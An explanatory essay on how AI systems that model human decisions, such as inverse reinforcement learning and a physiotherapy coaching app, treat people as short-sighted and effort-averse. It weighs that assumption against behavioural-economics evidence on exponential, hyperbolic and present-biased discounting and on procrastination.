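# Short-sightedness and effort costs in AI models of human decision-making, and the evidence from behavioural economics

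## Why AI researchers model people as short-sighted and averse to effort

Some AI systems use a model of how a person makes decisions, either to infer what the person wants or to help them get it. Both tasks require an assumption about how wants lead to behaviour. One common assumption is that people plan, but give too little weight to the future and dislike effort. Economists have studied both tendencies for decades, so researchers can compare the assumption with how people behave.

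A patient with an injured shoulder may want it healed and believe that her physiotherapist's exercises will heal it, yet skip them most evenings. *Tele-Rehabilitation and Tele-Diagnostics in Shoulder Disorders* (Todorović, Pavlović and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that 30 to 65 per cent of patients with muscle and joint conditions do not complete their prescribed exercises.

### The shoulder as a decision problem

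*Modeling Mobile Health Users as Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Shin, Swaroop and colleagues, 2023) models this patient for a phone app that coaches her. *Reinforcement Learning Interventions on Boundedly Rational Human Agents in Frictionful Tasks* (Nofshin, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) develops the model further. Both papers describe her situation as a Markov decision process, the usual way in AI to write down a problem where each choice affects the next one.

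The description starts with a list of states, which here are levels of progress from injured to healed, plus one for having given up. In each state she has two actions, to exercise or to skip. Transition probabilities give the chance of moving from one state to another. Exercising may take her up a level, and skipping carries some risk that she quits. "Markov" means that these chances depend only on her current state and action, not on how she got there.

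A reward is a number for how much she likes or dislikes what happens at a given step. The healed shoulder has a large positive reward, and each bout of exercise has a negative one, the effort cost *c* ("burden" in both papers), which she feels at the time. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward's weight once for each step of delay. If a step is a week, a reward six weeks away keeps 53 per cent of its weight when γ is 0.9 and a millionth when γ is 0.1.

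Her policy is what she does in each state. The best policy has the highest expected total of discounted rewards, *r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ and so on, where *r*₀ is the reward now and *r*₁ is the reward one step later.

A small calculation shows how these pieces produce a skipped exercise. Suppose that a week of exercise always moves her up one level and that giving up is worth nothing. If she is *n* weeks from recovery and the healed shoulder is worth *G*, then seeing the programme through is worth

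γⁿ*G* − *c*(1 + γ + … + γⁿ⁻¹).

Shin and colleagues use default values of 10 for the goal and 1 for the burden. With a γ of 0.9, the total is positive when recovery is six weeks away or less, so a patient six weeks from recovery starts. With a γ of 0.6, it is positive only in the last three weeks, so the same patient never starts, although she values a recovered shoulder just as much. With a γ of 0.1, the value they assign to a "myopic" patient, the total is zero even with one week left.

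In this model, the person solves her decision problem correctly, and her poor choices come from the numbers that go into it. The model also discounts exponentially, by the same factor at every step, so it leaves out hyperbolic discounting and present bias, which could lead her to decide on Sunday to exercise on Monday and then not do it.

If γ stays at 0.9 but the effort cost doubles to 2, the patient also finds the programme worthwhile only in the last three weeks. An observer would see the same behaviour from a woman who neglects the future as from one who finds the exercises very unpleasant.

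### Three uses

The oldest of the three uses is to infer what people want from what they do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward and the computer finds a good policy by trial and error. This works well for chess, where a win can count as 1 and a loss as −1, but badly for household work, because nobody knows how to write down the reward for cleaning a table. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, instead finds the reward that would explain observed behaviour. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that economists had independently developed much the same mathematics to estimate consumers' preferences. The largest published application they know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to learn how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills and scenery,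 and it improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent.

The method needs an assumption about how rewards lead to actions, including how short-sighted the person is. Rawat and Rust stress that many different rewards can explain the same behaviour, as in the simple case of the two shoulder patients. A system that assumes a γ of 0.9 for everyone will infer that the patient whose γ is really 0.6 hates exercise, or cares little about her shoulder. Researchers use the term misspecification for this kind of mismatch between the assumed model of a person and how the person really decides.

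Another use of these models is planning how to help someone. To choose what to send the patient and when, Shin and colleagues' app has to predict what she will do if left alone and what would change her mind. She stated her goal when she signed up, but the app lacks an explanation of why she is not pursuing it.

Most recently, researchers have used these assumptions to predict how people will treat AI tools. *When Thinking Pays Off* (Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025) models a person who can either accept an AI's answer or work the problem out alone, which takes effort. Even a perfectly rational person will sometimes accept the AI's answer while knowing that their own would be more reliable, because the extra accuracy is not worth the work. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) models workers who choose how much effort to put in today without considering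 how this will affect their skills later.

These uses place different requirements on the model. A model used to predict behaviour only has to predict it accurately, even if it is wrong about the causes. A model used in an app that tries to change behaviour also has to predict how the person will respond to a nudge they have not yet received. Inferring what someone wants is the most demanding use, because the model has to correctly separate the person's reward from their short-sightedness, and it can predict behaviour well without doing this.

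### Reasons that rest on evidence about people

The main argument from psychology is that human mistakes follow a pattern. Standard inverse reinforcement learning treats people as Boltzmann-rational, meaning that they choose better actions more often than worse ones and their errors are random. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, argue that a smoker who wants to quit but smokes every day is not making random errors. An algorithm that assumes random error will infer that she likes smoking. It may predict her smoking accurately and still be wrong about what she values. More data will not necessarily correct this. According to *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025), the random-error assumption leads to the right answer in the long run only for people who take the best action more often than any other, which the smoker does not.

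This criticism of random error seems right, but it does not establish that short-sightedness should replace it. Evans and colleagues also allow for false beliefs. Their experiment, about a walker who heads for a vegetarian cafe and ends up in a doughnut shop, tested how observers explain such behaviour, not how often it occurs.

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) provide more direct support in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*. They recorded 52 people crossing a simulated road and reanalysed data from 47 people overtaking cars on a simulated highway. The standard method, which assumes that people plan over the whole future, correctly predicted the participant's next action 54.9 per cent of the time in the crossing task and 62.9 per cent in the driving task. A method that limited how far ahead people look, and let that limit vary with the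 situation, raised those figures to 64.7 and 71.8 per cent on episodes it had not been trained on.

That is a sizeable gain, but short-sightedness here means a limit on how far ahead drivers plan, rather than heavy discounting of later rewards. The limit was between 2.4 and 4.8 seconds, with a learned estimate covering everything later, and the discount factor stayed at 0.99. The result therefore tells us little about how a patient weighs next month. It also counts against giving each person one fixed number for foresight, since the method is designed to let foresight change from moment to moment.

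The evidence linking discounting to exercise itself is weak. Tan, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the relationship between delay discounting and physical activity*, pooled ten studies with 1,782 participants and found a correlation of −0.155 between how steeply people discount delayed money and how active they are. Steeper discounters tended to be less active, as the model predicts, but differences in discounting accounted for about 2 per cent of the variation in activity.

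Shin and colleagues cite a review by Story, Vlaev and colleagues (2014), *Does temporal discounting explain unhealthy behavior?*, to support modelling their patient as myopic, but the review offers weaker support than the citation suggests. Story and colleagues did find that smokers, heavy drinkers and drug users discount money more steeply than other people. But physiotherapy is more like preventive health behaviour than addiction, and for preventive behaviour they report a meta-analysis of 16 studies in which the mean correlation with discounting was 0.04, indistinguishable from zero. They also conclude that when people act against their own health intentions, the trigger is often a cue in their surroundings or a change in their motivational state, neither of which a fixed γ represents.

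These studies mostly measure discounting with money, and Story and colleagues note that people's discount rates for money and for health barely correlate. A defender of the model could reasonably reply that the patient may be impatient about her shoulder even if she is patient about her savings. If so, the usual money questionnaires cannot provide the γ that the app needs.

Effort cost looks better founded. Todorović and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which fewer than half of the people with chronic shoulder pain kept to a booklet of home exercises. The barriers they mentioned most were pain during the exercises, lack of time and competing commitments, while enjoying the exercises helped most. Pain and boredom are effort costs in the model's sense, and lack of time could be counted as one. These reasons don't include recovery seeming too far off, although people may not be good at noticing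 this about themselves.

### Reasons that rest on convenience

Researchers also have practical reasons for using this model, one of which is the shortage of data. Nofshin and colleagues point out that learning methods from robotics may need thousands of interactions, while a health app gets tens to hundreds, and a patient who receives useless messages in the meantime may delete it. Their model of the patient has eleven parameters, counting the effects of the app's interventions. Google Maps, which had 110 million trips to learn from, used a model with 360 million. The shortage of data is a good reason to use a small model, but not to choose this one over another of the same size. Nofshin and colleagues say that theirs is not "psychologically verified", and they tested their planner on simulated patients.

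They also value parameters that a behavioural scientist can interpret, because each one suggests an intervention. If the effort cost is too high, the app can help the patient plan when and where she will exercise, so that starting is easier. If γ is too low, Shin and colleagues suggest putting the later consequence into the choice itself, so that she compares skipping today and losing mobility with exercising today and regaining it. If she underestimates her progress, the app could show her a graph of it. This is an advantage over a black box that only predicts whether she will exercise, but it partly depends on evidence that nobody has yet collected for this model. The remedy for a low γ works only if a low γ is the problem, and as the two patients showed, skipped exercises alone are not enough to tell whether it is.

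Modelling people as short-sighted also reduces computation. Inverse reinforcement learning has to solve the person's decision problem once for each reward it tries. The simplest method sweeps through all the states and updates the value of each, and the bound on the remaining error is multiplied by the discount factor γ with every sweep. Reducing that bound a hundredfold takes two sweeps when γ is 0.1, 44 when it is 0.9 and about 460 when it is 0.99. The number of states is a worse problem. Three features of the patient with ten levels each make a thousand states, and six make a million. Rawat and Rust explain that in general no algorithm avoids this growth.

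Assuming that people look only one step ahead simplifies the maths. Holstein and colleagues need only a few lines of algebra to work out when their decision-maker accepts the AI's answer, because the decision has no later consequences. This is reasonable for classifying a single image. It is a stronger assumption when today's choice affects the future, as in the model by Aouad and colleagues, where workers' skills fade if they lean on the AI. Aouad and colleagues defend the assumption by citing a KPMG and University of Melbourne survey of attitudes as evidence that people use AI myopically, but such a survey can hardly measure how much weight people give to their future skills. Their better defence is that the main results also hold for workers who do look ahead. They also assume that every additional unit of effort has the same cost, and acknowledge that they do so partly because it gives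 cleaner results.

It can be hard to tell whether researchers model people as short-sighted because the evidence supports it or because it is convenient. Kim and colleagues mention that in the Google Maps work, a model that looked only ten steps ahead predicted routes at least as well as one that looked ahead without limit. Drivers may plan ten steps at a time, or the shorter horizon may have needed less computation without making the predictions worse.

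There are good reasons to assume that people depart systematically from perfect planning in some way, but much weaker reasons to assume the values of 0.1 and 0.9 that Shin and colleagues give their myopic and farsighted patients. They use those values to illustrate two types of person and measured neither. It remains to be asked whether experiments find values close to these and, if not, whether the app would send the wrong message or do much the same thing anyway.

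## Four different things called short-sightedness

"Short-sightedness" and "myopia" can each mean four things: a low γ, steep hyperbolic discounting, present bias, or a limit on how far ahead a person looks. Shin and colleagues gave their myopic patient a γ of 0.1. Most experimental estimates can't be used to check that value, because psychologists mostly estimate a hyperbolic constant, behavioural economists mostly estimate a present bias, and neither converts into a γ.

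In all four models, a person multiplies each future reward by a weight that depends on its delay, adds up the results and picks the option with the largest total. The models differ only in the weighting function *D*, where *D*(*d*) is the weight of a reward *d* steps away and *D*(0) = 1.

### The formulas

Exponential discounting, the model behind the shoulder patient, sets

*D*(*d*) = γᵈ.

Economists credit exponential discounting to a 1937 paper by Paul Samuelson, although Fievet (2021), in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*, points out that Samuelson was mainly trying to measure utility. Its key property is stationarity, which means that the rate of exchange is the same between any two consecutive periods, as defined in *Axiomatization and Measurement of Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting* (Montiel Olea and Strzalecki, 2014). A person with a discount factor γ of 0.9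 a day will give up a tenth of a reward to have it today instead of tomorrow, and the same share to have it on day 100 instead of day 101.

A short planning horizon cuts the future off instead of shrinking it. With a horizon of *h* steps,

*D*(*d*) = 1 if *d* < *h*, and 0 otherwise.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) use this form in *Human irrationality*, in simulations of how different biases affect what an algorithm can learn about a person's rewards. The person is perfectly patient within the horizon. When *h* is 1, the person considers only the present step, like the workers in Aouad and colleagues' model. Kim and colleagues' version also takes account of what lies beyond the horizon.

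Hyperbolic discounting came out of animal experiments in the 1960s and 1970s. The psychologist George Ainslie coined the term, according to *Four days later in Cincinnati*, a paper on testing the model over time, and thought that all vertebrates discount in this way. Cheung (2024), in *Time Preference*, traces the model to James Mazur's work of 1987. The usual formula is

*D*(*d*) = 1/(1 + *kd*).

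If *k* is 1 per day, the first day of delay halves a reward's weight, while extending the delay from 30 days to 31 reduces the remaining weight by only about 3 per cent.

Present bias treats the current step as special and discounts exponentially after that:

*D*(*d*) = βδᵈ for every *d* of 1 or more.

Robert Strotz wrote in the 1950s about people whose preferences change over time. In 1968 Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak used β and δ to describe how one generation weighs the welfare of later ones. In 1997 Laibson applied the formula to one person's choices in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting*, which models a consumer who can lock savings into an asset that takes time to sell. Despite the title, the formula is not the hyperbola above, and economists now usually call it quasi-hyperbolic.

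Ericson and Laibson (2018) say in *Intertemporal Choice* that typical estimates put β well below 1 and δ close to 1. Suppose β is 0.8 and δ is 0.9999 a day. The first day of delay then reduces a reward's weight by about 20%, and it takes about six more years to reduce the remaining weight by another 20%.

The table gives the weight of a reward at four delays. The parameter values are illustrations, not estimates.

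| Model | 1 day | 7 days | 30 days | 365 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, γ = 0.9 a day | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.042 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ |
| Planning horizon, *h* = 10 days | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic, *k* = 1 a day | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.032 | 0.0027 |
| Present bias, β = 0.8, δ = 0.9999 a day | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.77 |

The hyperbolic discounter cares much less about a reward tomorrow than the exponential discounter does, but she is more patient when the delay is about five weeks or longer. An experimenter who asks about only one delay cannot tell the two apart.

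### One choice at two dates

Evans and colleagues introduce hyperbolic discounting with a choice between $100 now and $110 tomorrow, followed by the same choice 30 days off. For simplicity, the arithmetic below assumes the person enjoys the money on the day it arrives. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2015), in *Present Bias*, stress that all these models discount pleasures and pains, not payments, and a person with savings need not spend money on the day she gets it.

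With a γ of 0.9 a day, $110 tomorrow is worth 110 × 0.9 = $99, so the exponential discounter takes the $100 today. Thirty days before the choice, the $100 is worth $4.24 to her and the $110, which comes a day later, is worth $4.20, so she still prefers the $100. Each extra day of delay multiplies both values by 0.9, so the order cannot change. If her γ were 0.95, she would prefer the $110 at both dates.

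The person with a ten-day horizon gives both payments full weight and waits for the $110. Thirty days ahead, she gives both zero weight and has no preference. When the $100 is nine days away and the $110 is ten days away, only the $100 falls inside her horizon, so she prefers it, and a day later she switches to the $110. A pure planning horizon can therefore change someone's preference, but towards patience. Someone with a one-day horizon would take the $100 when it came.

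For the hyperbolic discounter with a *k* of 1, the $110 tomorrow is worth 110/2 = $55, so she takes the $100 today. When the $100 is still 30 days away, it is worth 100/31 = $3.23 and the $110 is worth 110/32 = $3.44, so she prefers to wait. This preference reversal happens nine days before the $100 is due, when both options are worth exactly $10. From then on she favours the $100.

The present-biased person also reverses her preference. On the day the $100 is available, she values the $110 at 110 × 0.8 × 0.9999 = $87.99, so she prefers the $100. From 30 days away, she values the $110 at $87.73 and the $100 at $79.76. At that distance β reduces both payments by the same proportion, so it doesn't affect which one she prefers. She keeps preferring the $110 until the $100 is available immediately.

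The same calculation applies to an exercise session. Ericson and Laibson suppose that exercise has an immediate cost *c* and a later benefit *b*, with δ set to 1 for simplicity. If *c* is 9, *b* is 10 and β is 0.8, exercising today is worth −9 + 8 = −1, so the person skips it. Exercising tomorrow is worth 0.8 × (−9 + 10) = 0.8, so she plans to do it then. When tomorrow comes, exercising that day is again worth −1, and she skips it again.

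A constant γ cannot produce this. If the benefit arrives *n* steps after the effort, a session today is worth −*c* + γⁿ*b*, and the same session tomorrow is worth γ times that, so the two always have the same sign. A low γ describes someone who skips tonight's exercises and intends to skip tomorrow's too. She might still abandon a plan because she twisted her ankle, but not merely because the time to exercise had come. Cheung concludes more generally that differences in this kind of patience do not predict impulsiveness or trouble with self-control. A constant γ is therefore an awkward fit for modelling patients who sign up for an app because they intend to do their exercises.

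A hyperbolic curve does not guarantee a reversal either. Ericson and Laibson describe a perfectly patient person who worries that a promised reward may fall through and does not know how large the risk is. Her choices among future rewards can look hyperbolic, because a promise that holds for the first month is probably one of the safer ones. But if the offer still holds on day 30, she now has reason to think it is one of those safer promises, so she sticks with the $110. Reversals appear when a person restarts the curve each day, so that the steep part always covers the next few days.

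### How long a step lasts

A discount factor means nothing until someone says how long a step is. With a γ of 0.1 per day, a person would turn down $100 today only for more than $1,000 tomorrow. A γ of 0.1 per 30-day month works out at 0.926 per day, and that person would happily wait a day for the $110. To convert from a short step to a longer one, raise γ to the number of short steps in the long one: 0.9 a day is 0.48 a week. (For hyperbolic discounting the conversion is a multiplication, so a *k* of 1 a day is 7 a week.)

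This affects the "farsighted" patient as well as the myopic one. If a step in the shoulder model is a week, the farsighted patient's γ of 0.9 gives a reward one year away about 0.4 per cent of the weight of an immediate one. Few people would call that farsighted in decisions about a career or a pension, though it may be farsighted enough for a six-week exercise programme.

O'Donoghue and Rabin use the same compounding to argue against exponential discounting in general. Someone who cares 1 per cent more about today than tomorrow would, at a constant rate, give next year a weight of 0.99³⁶⁵, or 0.026, and they think nobody is like this. Even a preference of 0.1 per cent for today over tomorrow implies a yearly factor of 0.69. That sounds reasonable for next year compared with now, but a constant rate also applies it to year eight compared with year seven, where it does not sound reasonable.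 They conclude that any noticeable impatience over a few days is evidence of present bias. This is a persuasive argument against one constant rate for all purposes, but a weaker objection to a γ that only has to cover the length of a physiotherapy programme.

Present bias also depends on the length of a step, and no formula corrects for this. The factor β applies to everything after the current step, so the choice of step also sets how long the present lasts. If β is 0.8, a person choosing between $100 today and $110 tomorrow takes the $100 when a step is a day, but waits for the $110 when a step is a month, because today and tomorrow then both count as now. O'Donoghue and Rabin give the example of monthly data that reflect thirty daily decisions, each with a small present bias. A researcher who fits a model with monthly steps to these data will find enormous impatience, and will then predict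 badly how the same person chooses between a pleasure now and one a month from now. Some economists' models of saving use steps of a year, and Ericson and Laibson note that this makes anything consumed this year count as immediate.

### Short-sightedness in the Bellman update

AI researchers usually build these ideas into the Bellman update, the calculation that a computer repeats to solve a Markov decision process:

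*V*(*s*) ← max over *a* of Σ *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) [*r* + γ*V*(*s′*)].

Here *V*(*s*) is the value of being in state *s*. For each action *a*, the computer adds the reward *r* to the value of the next state *s′* multiplied by γ. It averages this sum over the possible next states, weighting each by its probability *P*, and keeps the highest average. The sweeps described earlier apply this update, starting with every value at zero.

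Chan and colleagues model three kinds of short-sightedness by changing this line. They represent a low discount factor by reducing γ, and a short planning horizon by stopping after *h* sweeps. Since all values begin at zero, the first sweep includes only the immediate reward, and each further sweep adds rewards from one step later.

For hyperbolic discounting they replace the bracket with a formula that they take from Alexander and Brown:

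(*r* + *V*(*s′*)) / (1 + *kV*(*s′*)).

The divisor contains the value of the next state where one might expect the delay, and this has an odd consequence. Take a single reward *R* with a certain wait of *d* steps and nothing else on the way. Each step back in time turns *V* into *V*/(1 + *kV*), which is the same as adding *k* to 1/*V*. At a distance of *d* steps, the reward is therefore worth

*R*/(1 + *kdR*).

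This curve is a hyperbola, but it is steeper for larger rewards. With a *k* of 0.01, $100 in 30 days is worth $3.23 and $110 in 31 days is worth $3.13. When the $100 is available immediately and the $110 is a day away, they are worth $100 and $52.38. The person prefers the $100 both times. Adding the same delay to both options increases 1/*V* equally, so it never reverses a choice between two single rewards. Chan and colleagues' "hyperbolic" person discounts steeply at first and gently later, but she does not change her mind in this basic test. This may limit what their simulation results show about people who break their plans.

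Evans and colleagues produce the reversal by tracking the delay, *d*. Their planner multiplies each reward by 1/(1 + *kd*) and raises *d* by one with each step it looks ahead. When the person acts, *d* returns to zero. A sophisticated planner differs from a naive one in foreseeing these resets. Tracking the delay makes the computation larger, because the value of a state now depends on how far off it is. With ten states and thirty possible delays, the planner may need to compute 300 values instead of ten.

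Present bias requires a smaller change to the standard model, adding only one number, β. A programmer can compute long-run values *W* with δ alone, then have the simulated person choose the action with the highest expected *r* + βδ*W*(*s′*). This describes a naive person, who expects to follow the long-run plan from tomorrow. Chan and colleagues do not test this version.

Nofshin and colleagues, who call their version of the shoulder model a "chainworld", keep the exponential γ and leave hyperbolic discounting to future work. With a constant γ, they can find the patient's best policy by comparing two plans, always exercising and always skipping, and a short formula gives the value of each. Present bias would complicate this solution, because a patient may prefer to skip today and exercise every day from tomorrow.

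### How long "now" lasts

Hyperbolic discounting and present bias both produce reversals, but they explain them differently. O'Donoghue and Rabin say that economists adopted β and δ, the formula for present bias, largely because it was easier to work with, and that in the early years they worried about this. Many now believe that the simpler formula is also closer to the psychology. In their view, nearly all of the departure from consistent behaviour comes from the extra weight people give to the present, and the smooth hyperbolic curve wrongly attributes much of it to choices between later dates.

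One test is to delay both options. Experimenters sometimes do this for other reasons, since people may choose an immediate payment simply because it is certain and easy to collect. If present bias applies only to immediate payoffs, the delay removes both it and those other motives. Under hyperbolic discounting, some of the inconsistency should remain. When such experiments find little departure from exponential discounting, O'Donoghue and Rabin therefore count that as evidence for the β and δ model.

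They also concede that hardly anyone has compared the two formulas directly. Cheung's explanation is that psychologists and economists each design experiments that are poorly suited to testing the other's model. Psychologists usually make the sooner option immediate and vary the wait for the later one, sometimes up to 25 years. Economists vary whether the sooner option is immediate, and seldom pay out more than a year later.

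If people give the present special weight, the present ought to have a length. Ericson and Laibson describe an experiment by McClure and colleagues in which thirsty people strongly preferred a drink now to a larger one in five minutes, but were much more patient when choosing between a drink in 20 minutes and a larger one in 25. In *How soon is now?*, Balakrishnan, Haushofer and Jakiela compared immediate electronic payments in Kenya with payments at the end of the day, about four hours later. They found a β of around 0.9 for immediate payments and little present bias for end-of-day payments.

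The economist Ned Augenblick measured discounting over the first few days in more detail, using unpleasant work instead of money. According to the study's registration, *Short-term discounting in real-effort task* (Augenblick 2016), 99 participants practised the task for a week. Over the next three weeks, as a given work date approached, they answered text messages asking how many tasks they would do on that date at various wages. For example, someone might answer on Monday morning, Wednesday afternoon and Thursday afternoon about work on Friday afternoon. If people agree to less work as it gets closer, the size of the drop shows how much extra weight they give to immediate effort. Ericson and Laibson report the resulting discount factors as 0.94 for a delay of a few hours, 0.91 for a day and 0.87 for a week.

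These figures rule out a constant discount rate fairly decisively, because a factor of 0.91 a day would compound to 0.52 over a week. The simple hyperbola does not fit well either, because a *k* that gives 0.91 after one day gives 0.59 after seven. Present bias comes closest, since most of the fall happens on the first day, and much of that within hours.

A clean break between now and later does not fit the estimates perfectly, because the factor should then hardly change between a day and a week, and it falls from 0.91 to 0.87. At the same daily rate, a reward would lose more than nine-tenths of its weight in a year, the kind of implication O'Donoghue and Rabin use against exponential discounting. The present may fade out over several days, or the drop may only reflect error in the three estimates. Ericson and Laibson add that people may make room for future work by cutting back on other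 effort that week, which they cannot do at short notice. Part of the apparent impatience would then come from having little free time at short notice.

Ericson and Laibson also point out that if the present lasts only a few hours, present bias should have a limited effect on many decisions. Someone who shops online, for example, gets nothing immediately, even with next-day delivery. Present bias should affect the shoulder patient more, because the effort always comes at once and the recovery weeks later. If the present lasts an hour, an app can ask her at breakfast to commit to that evening's session, while she still wants to do it. If it lasts a day, the app has to ask her the day before.

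## Why people put things off: naive and sophisticated planners

An app that asks a patient at breakfast to commit to that evening's exercises helps her only if she would otherwise skip them. Whether she sees any point in committing depends on whether she expects to skip them. O'Donoghue and Rabin's *Doing It Now or Later* (1999) compares two extremes. A naive person is present-biased today but believes she won't be from tomorrow on. A sophisticated person has the same bias and knows it will persist. Both have the same preferences at every moment and differ only in how well they predict their future preferences.

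### Three patients who skip the same session

In the earlier exercise example, the effort cost is 9, the later benefit is 10 and β is 0.8. The naive and sophisticated patients both want to do the session in advance, but skip it when the evening comes. A third patient has no present bias, but she values the benefit at only 8, less than the effort cost, so she skips it too.

If asked at breakfast whether she will exercise, the naive patient says she will. The sophisticated patient says she would like to but probably won't, and the third says she doesn't intend to. If the app offers a binding appointment for a small fee, only the sophisticated patient pays, because the naive patient thinks she doesn't need it and the third doesn't want it.

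Economists call such an arrangement a commitment device. A person sets it up in advance to restrict her later choices or make some of them more expensive. People join Christmas savings clubs and check into alcohol clinics, which O'Donoghue and Rabin count as evidence of some sophistication. In 2015, however, they warned that not every apparent commitment shows sophistication. Someone who keeps buying snacks in small, expensive packets may be avoiding the temptation of a large packet at home, or she may predict each time that she won't want much. Assets that lock money away also tend to pay more, so a naive saver might choose them for the return.

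Observers can just as easily mistake a taste for a bias. A person who gets fat on potato chips may have a harmful self-control problem, or may think the pleasure is worth it. O'Donoghue and Rabin point out that both explanations fit her purchases, but she buys too many chips if the first is true and the right number if the second is. They later added that differences in how much people smoke probably have more to do with taste, prices and peer pressure than with differences in present bias.

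### The rule for delay

Some jobs need doing only once, such as booking a first appointment. Suppose the job takes an effort *c*, which the person feels at once, and each day of delay loses her *x* of the later benefit. Let *B* be the benefit if she does it today, and set δ to 1, so that present bias is the only discounting. Doing the job today is worth

−*c* + β*B*.

Doing it tomorrow is worth, from today's point of view,

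β(−*c* + *B* − *x*).

She prefers tomorrow when the second amount is larger, which simplifies to

*x* < *c*(1 − β)/β.

The benefit *B* does not appear in the threshold, so as long as the job is worth doing, its importance does not affect whether she does it today or tomorrow. With a β of 0.75, the threshold is a third of *c*, so she puts off a job with an effort cost of 9 whenever a day's delay loses her less than 3.

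Suppose the naive person loses 2 for each day she delays the job. She decides to do it tomorrow, but the next day she faces the same choice and puts it off again. After five days she has lost 10, more than she would have lost by doing the job at once, but those losses are in the past and don't affect her decision. If she has to finish by day 30, she does the job that day, having lost 58 through delay, and if there is no deadline she never does it.

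The sophisticated person knows she may put the job off again tomorrow, so she reasons backwards from the deadline. On day 29 she would wait, because one more day costs only 2. On day 28 she would do the job, because she knows that waiting would delay it until day 30 and cost 4. On day 27 she would wait, knowing she would do it on day 28. This pattern alternates back to the start, so she puts the job off on day 1 and does it on day 2. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that when the cost is immediate, a sophisticated person never loses more than (1 − β)/β times the largest effort cost. Here that limit is 3, and she loses 2.

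The standard example comes from the economist George Akerlof, who had a parcel to send and decided every day for months to send it the next day, until a friend offered to include it in a larger shipment. Kleinberg and Oren (2014), in *Time-Inconsistent Planning*, use the parcel to derive the same rule. They also consider a version in which the person feels the cost of waiting immediately, so it gets full weight too and the threshold falls from a third of *c* to a quarter, or *c*(1 − β).

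O'Donoghue and Rabin see some merit in the objection that anyone who has said "tomorrow" thirty times should have noticed the pattern, but they reply that people often fail to apply general lessons to the case in front of them. Many people know that they are too optimistic about finishing projects and are still too optimistic about the current one. Full sophistication does not easily explain this behaviour either, since a sophisticated person would not predict hundreds of times that she will start her diet tomorrow. Experiments are needed to measure how naive people are on average.

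### People who partly know themselves

Most people are presumably somewhere between naive and sophisticated. *Choice and Procrastination* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2000) models partial naivety by adding β̂, a person's belief about her future β. A sophisticated person's β̂ equals her β, a naive person's is 1, and a partially naive person's lies between her β and 1.

Suppose a person with a true β of 0.75 faces the same job, with an effort cost of 9 and a daily loss of 2. If she believes her future β will be 0.8, she behaves exactly like the sophisticated person. If she believes it will be 0.85, she expects to do the job promptly tomorrow, so she waits today, and she does the same every day. When the daily loss is 2.9, believing 0.76 instead of 0.75 is enough to produce the same endless delay. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that any degree of naivety, however slight, leads to severe procrastination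 in some situation.

An error of 0.01 is unlikely to stop anyone from ever doing a job. The result depends on a person who is certain of her forecast and never revises it. But it undermines economists' common habit of assuming full sophistication on the grounds that people are nearly sophisticated.

The same paper shows how adding a better option can leave someone worse off. Suppose a naive person has a β of 0.75, and a quick job takes an effort of 3 and brings 2 a day from then on. She does it today because the daily benefit is above the threshold of 1. A thorough job takes an effort of 30 and brings 5 a day, which is below its threshold of 10, so she puts it off. If the benefits last a year, the thorough job is clearly better. Offered both, she plans to do the thorough job tomorrow and ends up doing neither. O'Donoghue and Rabin suggest that an employee might join a company pension plan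 at once if it had a single fund, but delay if she had to choose among several.

### Starting and giving up

Procrastination can waste more effort when a project has several stages. O'Donoghue and Rabin (2002) show in *Procrastination on Long-Term Projects* that a naive person may put effort into the first stage and never finish, especially when the later stage is harder. If she can choose how to divide the work, she also tends to leave the harder part for later. For example, if a project needs 12 hours and she can work at most 8 hours a day, she is inclined to do 4 hours now and leave 8 for later. A fully sophisticated person never starts a project that she won't finish.

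Kleinberg and Oren put all these cases into one framework by drawing the task as a graph. Each node is a state of progress, and each edge is a step to another state and has a cost. (This is a Markov decision process in which actions have deterministic results and no state recurs.) At each node, the person evaluates every route to the goal, counting the cost of the next step in full and multiplying later costs and any final reward by β. She takes the first step of the route with the lowest perceived cost, or quits if even that cost exceeds the perceived reward. At the next node she calculates again. Kleinberg and Oren assume that she is naive throughout and that δ is 1.

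Dividing everything by β gives the same choices and makes the arithmetic easier. With a β of ½, she doubles the cost of the present step and leaves everything else unchanged. A path might have two steps, costing 1 and 4, and a reward of 7 at the end. At the start, the path seems to cost 2 × 1 + 4 = 6, which is below 7, so she takes the first step. Now the remaining step seems to cost 2 × 4 = 8, which is above 7, so she quits. She ends up 1 worse off than if she had never started, although finishing would have left her 2 better off.

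A longer example from Kleinberg and Oren shows how a deadline helps. A student has three weeks to complete two projects. Her effort in a week is 1 if she does no project, 4 if she does one and 9 if she does both, and passing the course is worth 16. Her β is again ½.

In week one, waiting a week and then doing one project a week seems to cost 2 + 4 + 4 = 10, while doing one project now and one next week seems to cost 8 + 4 + 1 = 13, so she waits. In week two, leaving both projects to week three seems to cost 2 + 9 = 11, while doing one now seems to cost 8 + 4 = 12, so she waits again. In week three, doing both projects seems to cost 18, so she drops the course. If the teacher requires one project by the end of week two, she does one in week two and one in week three, and passes. The deadline only removes an option, which could never help someone without present bias.

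### How bad the delay can get

Akerlof's parcel loses a fixed amount each day, so the damage grows in proportion to the delay. The damage can be much worse if the job becomes harder over time. Kleinberg and Oren consider a person who can finish a job at any point or wait another day without any effort, while the effort needed to finish is multiplied by the same factor each day. A naive person waits as long as that factor is below 1/β. With a β of 0.75, she would put off a job that takes 30 per cent more effort each day, because 0.75 × 1.3 is less than 1. After 30 days, the job takes about 2,600 times as much effort as it did at first.

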